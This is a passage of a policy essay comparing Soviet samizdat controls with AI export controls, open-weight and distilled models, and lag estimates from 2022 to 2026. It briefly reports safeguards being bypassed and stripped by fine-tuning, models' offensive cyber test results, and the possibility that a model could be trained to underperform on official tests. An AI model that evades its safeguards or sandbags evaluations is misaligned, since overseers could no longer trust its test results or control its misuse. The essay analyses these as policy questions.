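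Their book is about Eastern Europe, but the timing of events in the Soviet Union fits their argument at least as well. By the mid-1980s, according to *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union* (2011), virtually all the prominent dissidents were in prison or exile, had emigrated, or were dead. The KGB had arrested the last editor of the *Chronicle* sixteen months before Gorbachev took office. The reforms therefore came when pressure from samizdat was weaker than it had been for nearly twenty years. If that pressure had forced the leadership to reform, the reforms should have come in the late 1960s or the 1970s, when it was strong.

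### Radio, money and Gorbachev

Foreign radio had a much larger audience than typescripts, but it does not fit the timing any better. Radio Liberty had been reading samizdat on air since the late 1960s, and the authorities jammed it until the end of 1988, when the reforms were well under way. Radio is also hard to separate from samizdat, which supplied much of what made Radio Liberty worth hearing. Corti, quoted by Cold War Radio Museum, argued that samizdat turned the station into "a real 'domestic' service", because it could broadcast texts by people living in the country.

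Economic trouble fits the dates better. American Affairs, discussing Vladislav Zubok's history of the Soviet collapse, reports that falling oil prices in the mid-1980s led to a 45 per cent rise in foreign debt. This gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to change economic policy, but they could have cut spending and kept censorship, without publishing banned writers such as Pasternak. When Poland's economy was in a terrible state in 1981, its government responded by imposing martial law.

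Zubok blames Gorbachev's reforms more than the problems they were meant to fix. Kotkin has called the Soviet Union before those reforms "lethargically stable", and it might well have lasted for years under a more cautious leader. This explanation fits the timing best, because the unofficial periodicals, the banned books in magazines and the mass demonstrations all followed decisions by the Soviet leadership. It does not explain why Gorbachev and his advisers thought openness would help.

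Samizdat may have had some influence on the reforms. Stelmakh noted that many of its readers held positions of cultural authority, and officials had to read it to suppress it. Chernyaev, the Central Committee official who recorded Andropov's figures in his diary, became Gorbachev's foreign-policy adviser in 1986. A readership of 200,000 could matter a good deal if it included the editors, economists and Party staff who would run the reforms. But the same officials also travelled abroad, read restricted translations of Western books and could see that the shops were empty. No one has shown that a particular typescript led to a particular decision, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could.

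### Komaromi's answer

In *Soviet Samizdat*, Komaromi (2022) argues that samizdat let scattered people think of themselves as members of a community, and that this could be "a powerful social force". She rejects the view that samizdat was unimportant because few people took part and it had little visible effect on the regime. Her 2012 article describes many such communities, drawing on the philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea that a society can have several publics with their own concerns, instead of a single public debate. Human rights activists, Jewish activists, Baptists, poets, rock musicians and avant-garde artists each formed a public.

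These groups did not always welcome one another. In 1979 several women in Leningrad produced a typed feminist collection, *Woman and Russia*. One of them, Yulia Voznesenskaya, later said that dissidents were generally baffled by it or ridiculed it, and dismissed as vulgar her account of how prison staff humiliated young women. She thought the city's unofficial poets and artists were more sympathetic. The women could find readers with a typewriter and a few friends, but the collection might never have appeared if they had belonged to a single movement that depended on the approval of well-known dissidents.

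A sense of community is hard to measure, but historians can check one implication of Komaromi's argument. If samizdat had created groups able to act, their members should have been unusually active once the danger passed. Many were. Sakharov won a seat in the new Soviet parliament in 1989, and Sergei Kovalev, who had gone to a camp for his work on the *Chronicle*, entered the Russian parliament in 1990. Podrabinek was running a weekly news bulletin within months of the first prisoner releases. But these are famous cases, and millions of people who had never typed a banned page also demonstrated and voted for reformers.

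The Baltic republics show the same difficulty. Lithuania had the most durable underground periodical in the Soviet Union, and in March 1990 it became the first republic to declare independence. Estonia had much less samizdat, but its parliament had already declared Estonian law supreme over Soviet law in November 1988. A strong samizdat network may have helped the Lithuanians to organise, but it was clearly not essential.

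### Poland and its neighbours

Kotkin and Gross treat Poland, the hardest case for their argument, as an exception. They accept that the Polish opposition had organisations, meeting places and "a fully articulated alternative to the regime". *Tygodnik Mazowsze* and thousands of smaller publications had kept Solidarity's supporters in touch after martial law, so the government had someone to negotiate with in February 1989. In the June election, the opposition won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate.

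| Country | Underground publishing before 1989 | How communist rule ended |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Thousands of printed titles, the largest in tens of thousands of copies | Talks from February 1989, then an election in June |
| Hungary | A few printed journals in about 1,000 copies, and some books | Talks from June 1989, with few street protests |
| Czechoslovakia | Mostly typed books, about a dozen copies at a time | Demonstrations and a general strike in November 1989 |
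| East Germany | Very little | Demonstrations and mass departures in autumn 1989 |
| Romania | Almost none | An uprising in December 1989, with 1,104 deaths by the official count |
| Soviet Union | About 300 typed periodicals over thirty years | Reforms from above, then the break-up of the country in 1991 |

Communist rule ended in every country on this list, so a large underground press cannot have been necessary, though it may have affected how that rule ended. Poland, which had the largest underground press, was the first to negotiate an end to Communist rule, while Romania, which had almost none, had the bloodiest revolution. Hungary doesn't fit this pattern, because its underground press was small and its transition was peaceful. According to Kotkin and Gross, Party reformers there had to build up the opposition to have someone to negotiate with. Six countries are also too few to separate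 the effect of publishing from that of the Catholic Church, Solidarity or the brutality of the Romanian dictatorship.

*Out of the Ice*, a review in the Dublin Review of Books, argues against Kotkin that the regime would never have dreamed of giving up power, "economic collapse or not", without growing pressure from a confident and well-led people. This is convincing for Poland but much less so for East Germany, where people found their confidence within a few weeks of discovering that the police would not shoot. Poland may also have influenced its neighbours by going first, since they could see that Moscow had accepted a government led by Solidarity. If so, Polish underground printing had some effect on countries that had barely any of their own.

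Eichwede (2006), in *The Samizdat Archipelago*, claims more broadly that dissidents and their samizdat changed Eastern Europe. But he also argues that samizdat was impossible under complete totalitarianism, and appeared only when the state had to modernise and was losing some of its ability to rule. On that view samizdat was partly a symptom of the regimes' weakness, and that weakness may have caused some of the change that seems to be due to samizdat.

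On the evidence, samizdat had a real political effect in Poland, where it was printed in bulk and tied to a mass movement. In the Soviet Union it preserved texts and facts and prepared a few thousand people for public life, but it did not cause the reforms.

### What the controls achieved

Soviet rules on presses and duplicators kept banned works from a mass audience for three decades. *Novyi Mir*'s sales in 1989 suggest how large that audience was. At four readers a copy, its 1.5 million copies would have reached six million people, thirty times Stelmakh's figure for samizdat. Typists could not have supplied that many readers, and people who tried to use better equipment were easier to catch. Unofficial Baptist groups built their own printing presses, but according to Komaromi the authorities regularly found and confiscated them.

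The controls on machines did much less to limit the number of different texts in circulation, and the threat of punishment probably mattered more. The 200 or so unofficial periodicals of the late 1980s appeared after the arrests eased but before the Politburo lifted the controls on copiers. Their editors could have typed them ten years earlier on the same machines. The main change was that editors had less to fear, though some also had better access to office copiers and computers by then.

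The controls also didn't stop people who badly wanted a particular book and knew whom to ask. Students in a Moscow hall of residence were reading *The Gulag Archipelago* in 1975, but a factory worker in a provincial town, with no access to foreign radio and no friend who typed samizdat, would probably have had to wait until *Novyi Mir* published it in 1989.

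## Small and distilled AI models as substitutes for controlled ones, 2022 to 2026

Governments have tried to control advanced AI mostly by controlling equipment, as the Soviet state did with printing. An AI language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a program that uses them to predict text. Training, the process that sets the numbers, can require thousands of specialised chips running for months. After that, anyone who has the file and enough computer memory can run the model. A government can try to restrict the chips, the training, the file, or access to a model that runs on a company's servers. Since 2022 American officials and legislators have written rules for all four.

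### Chips and compute thresholds

In October 2022 the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips bound for China and the equipment for making them. It later extended the rules to other countries whose buyers might pass the chips on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the controls then moved from chips to models. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and capped the computing power that most countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 per cent of the proceeds.

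Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent. The chip controls don't fully explain the gap, because American companies also had the most money to spend. Stewart (2026), in the same newsletter, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia despite the controls.

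Under a compute threshold, a legal rule applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The Act presumes that a model above it poses a "systemic risk" and requires the developer to test the model, manage the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, uses a threshold ten times as high, 10^26. It requires developers above that threshold to publish safety information and report serious incidents but, like the EU's Act, does not ban large models.

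A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a twenty-eighth of the Californian one, so the model would fall below both however good it was.

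### Access to a running model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring it to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the department reportedly acted because someone had found a way round the models' safeguards, which gave users access to the models' full ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

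Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter safeguards.

Lawyers noted that the government had never before enforced export controls against the use of a running model, as opposed to shipments of chips or transfers of weights. The order worked quickly, but it cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. The French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski expect such orders to push other countries towards alternatives, including models they can download.

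Developers also set limits of their own. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said they were the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for it. Anthropic can enforce these limits because the model stays on servers where the company can check accounts, refuse requests and cut people off, none of which it could do to someone running a copy at home.

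### What people can use instead

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, make most of the leading ones. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy, and a government can do so only if it finds the computer that holds it.

The biggest open-weight models are too large for most people to run on their own computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes of memory, as much as 44 well-equipped laptops have in total. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts it, and a government can regulate that company.

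People who want to run a model at home need a smaller one. Small models store fewer facts and are more likely to make mistakes in a long task. Users can also round the parameters, for example from 16 bits each to 4, which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, and harsher rounding reduces it more.

Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists models that fitted on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory in May 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B took up 15 gigabytes at 4-bit precision and scored 46 on a general index of ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from nine months earlier, had more than four times as many parameters and took up about four times as much memory, but scored 33. The index scores probably come from tests at higher precision, so the laptop versions may be a little worse.

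Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a 32-billion-parameter model, based on one of Alibaba's, that it had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. In data from Epoch AI, this model scored 62 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 47 per cent for Alibaba's own version of the same size, which was four months older. Distillation requires somebody to build the stronger model first, and the smaller model learns only what the stronger one's answers cover, including some of its mistakes.

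| Substitute | What the user gains | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Freedom from the developer's access rules | Some months of progress; the largest still need rented servers |
| Small model | Runs on a home computer | Breadth of knowledge, and reliability in long tasks |
| Lower precision | About a quarter of the memory at 4 bits | Some accuracy |
| Distilled model | Much of a stronger model's skill at low cost | Whatever the stronger model's answers did not cover |

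A single model can have all four properties. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, is distilled and fairly small, and anyone can download it and store its weights at 4 bits each.

### Unauthorised distillation

Leading developers forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this, but gave no figures. In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models.

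Later that month, Anthropic made the most detailed accusation, saying that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Such accounts are hard to pick out because they averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary use.

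Sixteen million exchanges is a lot for distillation. DeepSeek made its small versions of R1 with about 800,000 examples. But sixteen million exchanges contain very little text compared with what is needed to train a model from scratch. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than a fifth of 1 per cent of a 20-trillion-token training set. The three companies still had to train large models of their own, and distillation would at most have improved those models.

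Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for chip controls. The accusations could still be true, but outsiders can't check the numbers because only the accusers can see the account records. No one outside these companies knows how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation.

### How far behind the substitutes are

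Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar comparisons, several based on the group's own index of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

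| Comparison with the best closed models | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Leading open-weight models, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
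| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Models that fit on one gaming graphics card | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |

The gap has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind closed models at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Closed laboratories may have reached the same scores before releasing their models, so their real lead could be longer.

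The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. Llama 3.1 came out 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o, so on Raschka's index an open-weight model had matched GPT-4o in about ten weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using different tests, found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a lag of seven months.

The figure for gaming cards is sixteen months old but seems to be the most recent one. It is for a single card costing under $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. In late July 2025 the best small model in Epoch AI's data, from Alibaba, scored 53 on a general index, one point above a leading OpenAI model from eight months earlier. About a week later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 69. A lag of eight months could therefore still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular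 tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

The gap matters most to governments in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between two OpenAI models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. The leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test on flaws in a browser engine, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed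 in about 20 of 41 tasks.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. An ordinary customer would get less help from those models, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal who cannot get an unrestricted closed model, the gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models may be smaller in practice than these results suggest.

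Three months later the best open-weight models could do more. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. That is easier than finding unknown flaws, so the result does not show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models.

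The American government debated a ban on open-weight models that summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban could have discouraged companies from hosting the models, but it could not have recalled the copies already on people's computers. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted the export of strong encryption. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software anyway, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000.

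### The case for a shrinking lead

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will end up close to the largest ones because extra computation buys less and less. They start from a published formula for how a language model's errors fall with training:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of training operations, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. No amount of computation gets the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30 per cent of the remaining loss above 1.7, so the improvements get smaller.

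They then compare two developers who both start with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps its budget at $1,000, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. For both, chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective, so even the developer with the fixed budget gets nearly four times as much effective computation as the year before. With these figures, the formula gives the following gaps.

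| Years after the start | Larger developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | About $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | About $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | About $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | About $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. After ten years the larger developer spends more than 300,000 times as much as the smaller one, yet its advantage is less than half its peak. With an older estimate of how quickly returns diminish, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments may have only a limited period in which large companies are far ahead and rules aimed at those companies work well.

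The lead shrinks faster for people who only want to run a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run tests on AI models, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost between $100 and $200 in a year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the best models within a fixed price range had been catching up with the best models overall. When they compared models by number of parameters, however, the data were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even wider.

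Their argument rests on two assumptions, and they say either may fail. One is that everyone trains models on the same fixed body of human text. But developers now also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model trained this way may go beyond anything in the text. The formula gives little information about such training.

The other assumption, that a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness, may not hold. Arithmetic makes up a tiny share of all text, so a model could be hopeless at it and still have a low loss. Small differences also add up over a long task. If all 32 steps in the network attack were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 65 per cent of its attempts would get each step right 98.7 per cent of the time, and one that succeeded in 10 per cent would get each step right 93.1 per cent of the time. The steps were not equally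 hard, but the example shows how a gap of less than six percentage points per step could produce the large difference in the test.

### Why the largest developers may stay ahead

Better methods and cheaper chips also help large developers, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in a 2023 paper on computing efficiency. They distinguish an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given level of ability, from a "performance effect", which lets everybody do more with the computation they already have. The developers with the most computation therefore tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, which gives them and governments some time to prepare before others catch up.

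Gundlach and colleagues include this effect in their calculation, since both developers benefit equally from progress. The gap in loss still shrinks because of the shape of their formula. The disagreement is about whether abilities level off as the loss does. If each improvement makes a new kind of work possible, the leader can stay well ahead in practice even when the gap in loss is tiny.

Recent experience gives the reply some support. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects says open-weight models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open-weight models to take over more of the repetitive work, while closed laboratories may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A small developer has few users, and so has little of this feedback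 to train on.

The largest developers can also run far more copies of their models. If two companies had equally good models but one had a thousand times as many chips, that company could search a thousand times as much software for flaws in the same week. Gundlach and colleagues' formula leaves this out because it compares the quality of single models.

Both sides could be right about different uses. Someone defending a bank's computers against the best attackers needs a model about as good as theirs, so a lead of a few months is valuable. A fraudster needs only a model that can write convincing emails, and once a small model can do that, the best models' lead makes no difference to the fraudster.

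### What small models can already do

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, examines the fraudster's case. Puri first downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open-weight models and worked out how large a model had to be to reach a given average score. The size needed to score 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. The highest score in the data was only 52 per cent, and the data stop in 2025, so the best small models are now considerably better than the ones Puri studied.

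Puri then took real cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and fake images, and estimated how much computation an AI model would need to reproduce each one. Puri treated each campaign as a series of texts, images or recordings made by models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, measured the work on an older Nvidia chip, and varied the assumptions to get a range. For every campaign, that chip or a high-end Apple desktop computer could handle most of the range, and neither is under export control. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for the most demanding version of any campaign.

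These figures show that the computing is cheap, but not that the campaigns would work. Puri concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size are good enough, but cites some experiments that suggest they are. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

The disinformation case is the weakest. Puri bases it on automated accounts that posted between 50,000 and 100,000 messages around the Brexit referendum, and describes them as "thought to have influenced" the event. A home computer producing 50 tokens a second could write 100,000 messages of 50 tokens each in a little over a day. But writing short messages was never very expensive, and the number of posts doesn't show how many votes they changed. A campaign also needs accounts that look real and people who read their posts, and a small model helps much less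 with those.

Puri's most useful finding for lawmakers is that training a recommendation system, predicting protein structures and transcribing calls for a call centre each took more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. A government that lowered its limits on computing far enough to stop the fraudster would therefore already have restricted these ordinary uses. Limits can still restrict harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance, and Puri accepts that they are worth having for that reason.

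Puri suggests testing what models can do instead of counting computing operations, building better defences, and teaching people to recognise fakes. All three have problems. Developers could train a model to do badly on an official test, and many organisations can't afford good defences. Puri also suggests guarding the other things an attacker needs. A model might help someone design a virus, but that person would still need a laboratory and materials to make it.

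## Where the comparison between samizdat and AI models holds and fails

Writers on AI have mentioned the typewriters and photocopiers of the Soviet bloc, but only in passing. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), starts from George Orwell's idea that tanks favour despots, because they are expensive and hard to make, while muskets favour ordinary people. Stanley suggests that the copying machine, which Soviet dissidents used, may be a more democratic technology than television, and sees some hope that language models will turn out more like muskets than tanks. Pessimists Archive's *Remember Typewriter Licenses?* describes how communist Romania licensed typewriters, then advises people, in one sentence, to remember this when they debate language models.

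Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between samizdat and AI controls, so neither historians nor AI researchers have had a chance to criticise the one below.

Comparing samizdat with AI models needs some caution. Von Zitzewitz has warned against loose parallels between samizdat and the internet. Such parallels date back to the early Russian internet, when samizdat came back into use as a metaphor, according to ARTMargins' *The Russian Internet*. Steiner (2008), in *S T-amizdat*, argues that samizdat differed so much from one socialist country to the next that even the usual definition is misleading. A comparison with AI is safer if it is limited to what happens when a government restricts the best tool for a job and people still have a worse one.

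### Three kinds of substitute

A smudged typescript was slow to make and unpleasant to read, but it could replace a printed book because it contained the full text. A noisy tape could only partly replace a factory-made record, but it preserved the words of the songs, which were what listeners wanted. Other substitutes failed completely for longer works. A dozen friends could memorize *Requiem* but not a novel, and a bone record held three minutes of music, which was too little for a symphony.

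Whether an AI model is a good substitute depends on the task. The same small model might translate a leaflet as well as the best model, draft a long report with mistakes that an editor can fix, and be unable to break into a company's network. Two articles from the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, illustrate this. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026) states that the latest open-weight models are "all any activist needs today". *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) accepts that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants that activists want.

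Samizdat showed that people who badly want something will put up with a poorer tool, so controlling the better tool limits scale and convenience more than access. The same lesson applies to AI tasks that a substitute can do well enough. If a substitute cannot do the task at all, controlling the best models works, but only until a substitute becomes good enough.

A typewriter made about as many carbon copies in 1985 as in 1956, so Soviet typists could never supply a mass audience. The Poles did so only by getting different machines. The AI models that people can use in place of a restricted one, however, improve every few months. OpenAI released GPT-4, which cost about $100 million, in March 2023. By late 2024, according to the ACLU, people could run equally powerful models on consumer laptops. A government that tried to keep people from running a model as capable as GPT-4 on their laptops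 would have succeeded for only about twenty months.

The threshold may also not be sharp. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. That success rate would be nearly useless to an attacker who could try only once. If each attempt really had a 10 per cent chance and failures had no consequences, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, defenders might notice the early failures.

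### How much delay a control buys

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a substitute three months behind the best model trails it by about 3.5 points, and one seven months behind trails it by about 8. If the best model reaches some dangerous level on 1 January, these substitutes will reach it between 1 April and 1 August.

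This assumes that both keep improving at the same speed. The table starts with a substitute 8 points behind and varies the speeds.

| Best model's gain per year | Substitute's gain per year | Delay for a level the best model reaches today | Delay for a level it reaches in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 14 points | 7 months | 7 months |
| 14 points | 10 points | 10 months | 19 months |
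| 14 points | 16 points | 6 months | 3 months |
| 28 points | 28 points | 3 months | 3 months |

The delay therefore grows each year if a control slows the substitute's progress, but it shrinks if the control only keeps the substitute a few points behind and AI progress speeds up. Chip controls might slow the substitute's progress. Theft of a leading model's weights could end the delay at once, because the thief would have the model itself.

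Forecasts of the delay can also be wrong. In mid-2026 *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in six to twelve months. By Raschka's measure of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, equalled a score that no publicly available closed model had reached before September, so it had already overtaken the Fable that the government restricted in June. In cybersecurity, the government's concern, a lag of six or seven months would mean that open-weight models catch up around the end of the year.

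A delay is useful only if someone uses the time to prepare. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and its developer gives the software's maintainers access first. If they fix 100 flaws a month, a three-month delay leaves 700 for attackers to find with a substitute, and a seven-month delay leaves 300. If they wait for attacks to start before fixing anything, neither delay helps. A delay also doesn't help when the substitute can already do the harmful task, which Puri argues is the case for email fraud.

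### Copying a model and copying a book

Soviet controls concentrated on copying because the state could not control writing. Akhmatova needed only a pencil and paper to compose *Requiem*, but reaching even a few thousand readers took a great deal of typing. By contrast, training a leading AI model takes a data centre and a very large budget, while copying it costs almost nothing.

A practised typist needed about 50 hours to make five copies of a 400-page novel. A 15-gigabyte model takes 20 minutes to download over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. The copy is exact, so a model that has passed through a hundred computers works as well as the original. One website can supply the model to everyone who asks. By contrast, the samizdat journal *Nomer* existed in a single copy per issue that only the editors' friends could read, Komaromi told the magazine Triple Canopy.

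The Soviet authorities could therefore weaken samizdat by making people less willing to lend and retype texts. But people can still download an AI model even if 99 in 100 of its users never pass it on.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once somebody has downloaded a copy of a model, the developer can no longer monitor, update or withdraw that copy. The Soviet authorities had the same problem with *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* once people had copies at home.

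People also alter the models they copy, usually on purpose, whereas most of a typist's changes were mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's model-customisation service to break the safeguards of one of its closed models with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI can screen what customers do with that service or close it, but a developer can't screen or stop the retraining of a model that people have downloaded.

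### Hardware and foreign supply

Anyone who could read could use a typescript, but running an AI model takes a computer, and the best open-weight models need rented servers. In this respect AI is closer to magnitizdat, which spread only after Soviet factories had made millions of tape recorders. Access to suitable machines is still very uneven. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI models normally run on. People elsewhere have to send their data abroad or use a smaller model.

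Renting a server gives its operator a chance to watch the user or refuse service. The Human Rights Foundation offers activists a model that runs in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a rented computer whose contents the operator cannot read. The operator could still shut the model down.

Foreign open-weight models resemble tamizdat because people get from abroad what they cannot get at home. eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the American restrictions of 2026 raised interest in open models, particularly Chinese ones. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that July, Lawfare relayed a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. Any such lobbying could have been motivated by safety, but free competing models also threatened the companies' business.

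Russian officials have proposed limits on foreign models that send users' data abroad, according to the Human Rights Foundation (*HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9*). A model downloaded and run at home would send no data anywhere, so such a law might not affect it.

Each copy of a smuggled book had to be carried across the border, while a single download of an AI model can supply a whole country. But tamizdat came from many independent publishers that no one government could stop, and printing was cheap. The CIA's entire book programme cost $2.7 million in 1990. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of training a recent open-weight model at over $100 million, more than ten times as much even after inflation. The blog points out that the supply of these models depends on a few Chinese companies that spend heavily on them and give them away. It argues that an American ban on hosting the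 models would achieve little, but that the Chinese government could stop its companies from making new ones.

### When one user is enough

A banned novel with one reader had almost no political effect, so the Soviet authorities could let thousands of people read samizdat as long as they kept it from a mass audience. An AI control can stop nearly everyone and still fail, because one person with a capable model might do serious harm.

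A control that lets a few people through can still be worth having. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out some attack, and each would have a 1 per cent chance of success with a strong enough model. With no control, ten would succeed on average, and at least one success is almost certain. A control that stops 99 per cent of them leaves ten people and cuts the chance of any success to about 10 per cent. This calculation is optimistic because it treats all 1,000 as equally able, while the ten who get round the control are likely to be the most skilled and determined. If each of those ten had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 89 per cent.

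The type of harm also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against an early ban because AI-assisted crime will probably start small, and governments react strongly once something has gone wrong. The post notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. An AI model that made such attackers twice as effective would probably cause a small disaster, and a political panic, before another model made them a thousand times as effective. The argument's main weakness, which the post acknowledges, is that attempts are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack between those two models. The argument is more convincing for hacking, which happens every day, than for engineered viruses.

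### Whether a control should work

The Soviet controls on printing worked fairly well for decades, but how well a control works does not show whether it is justified.

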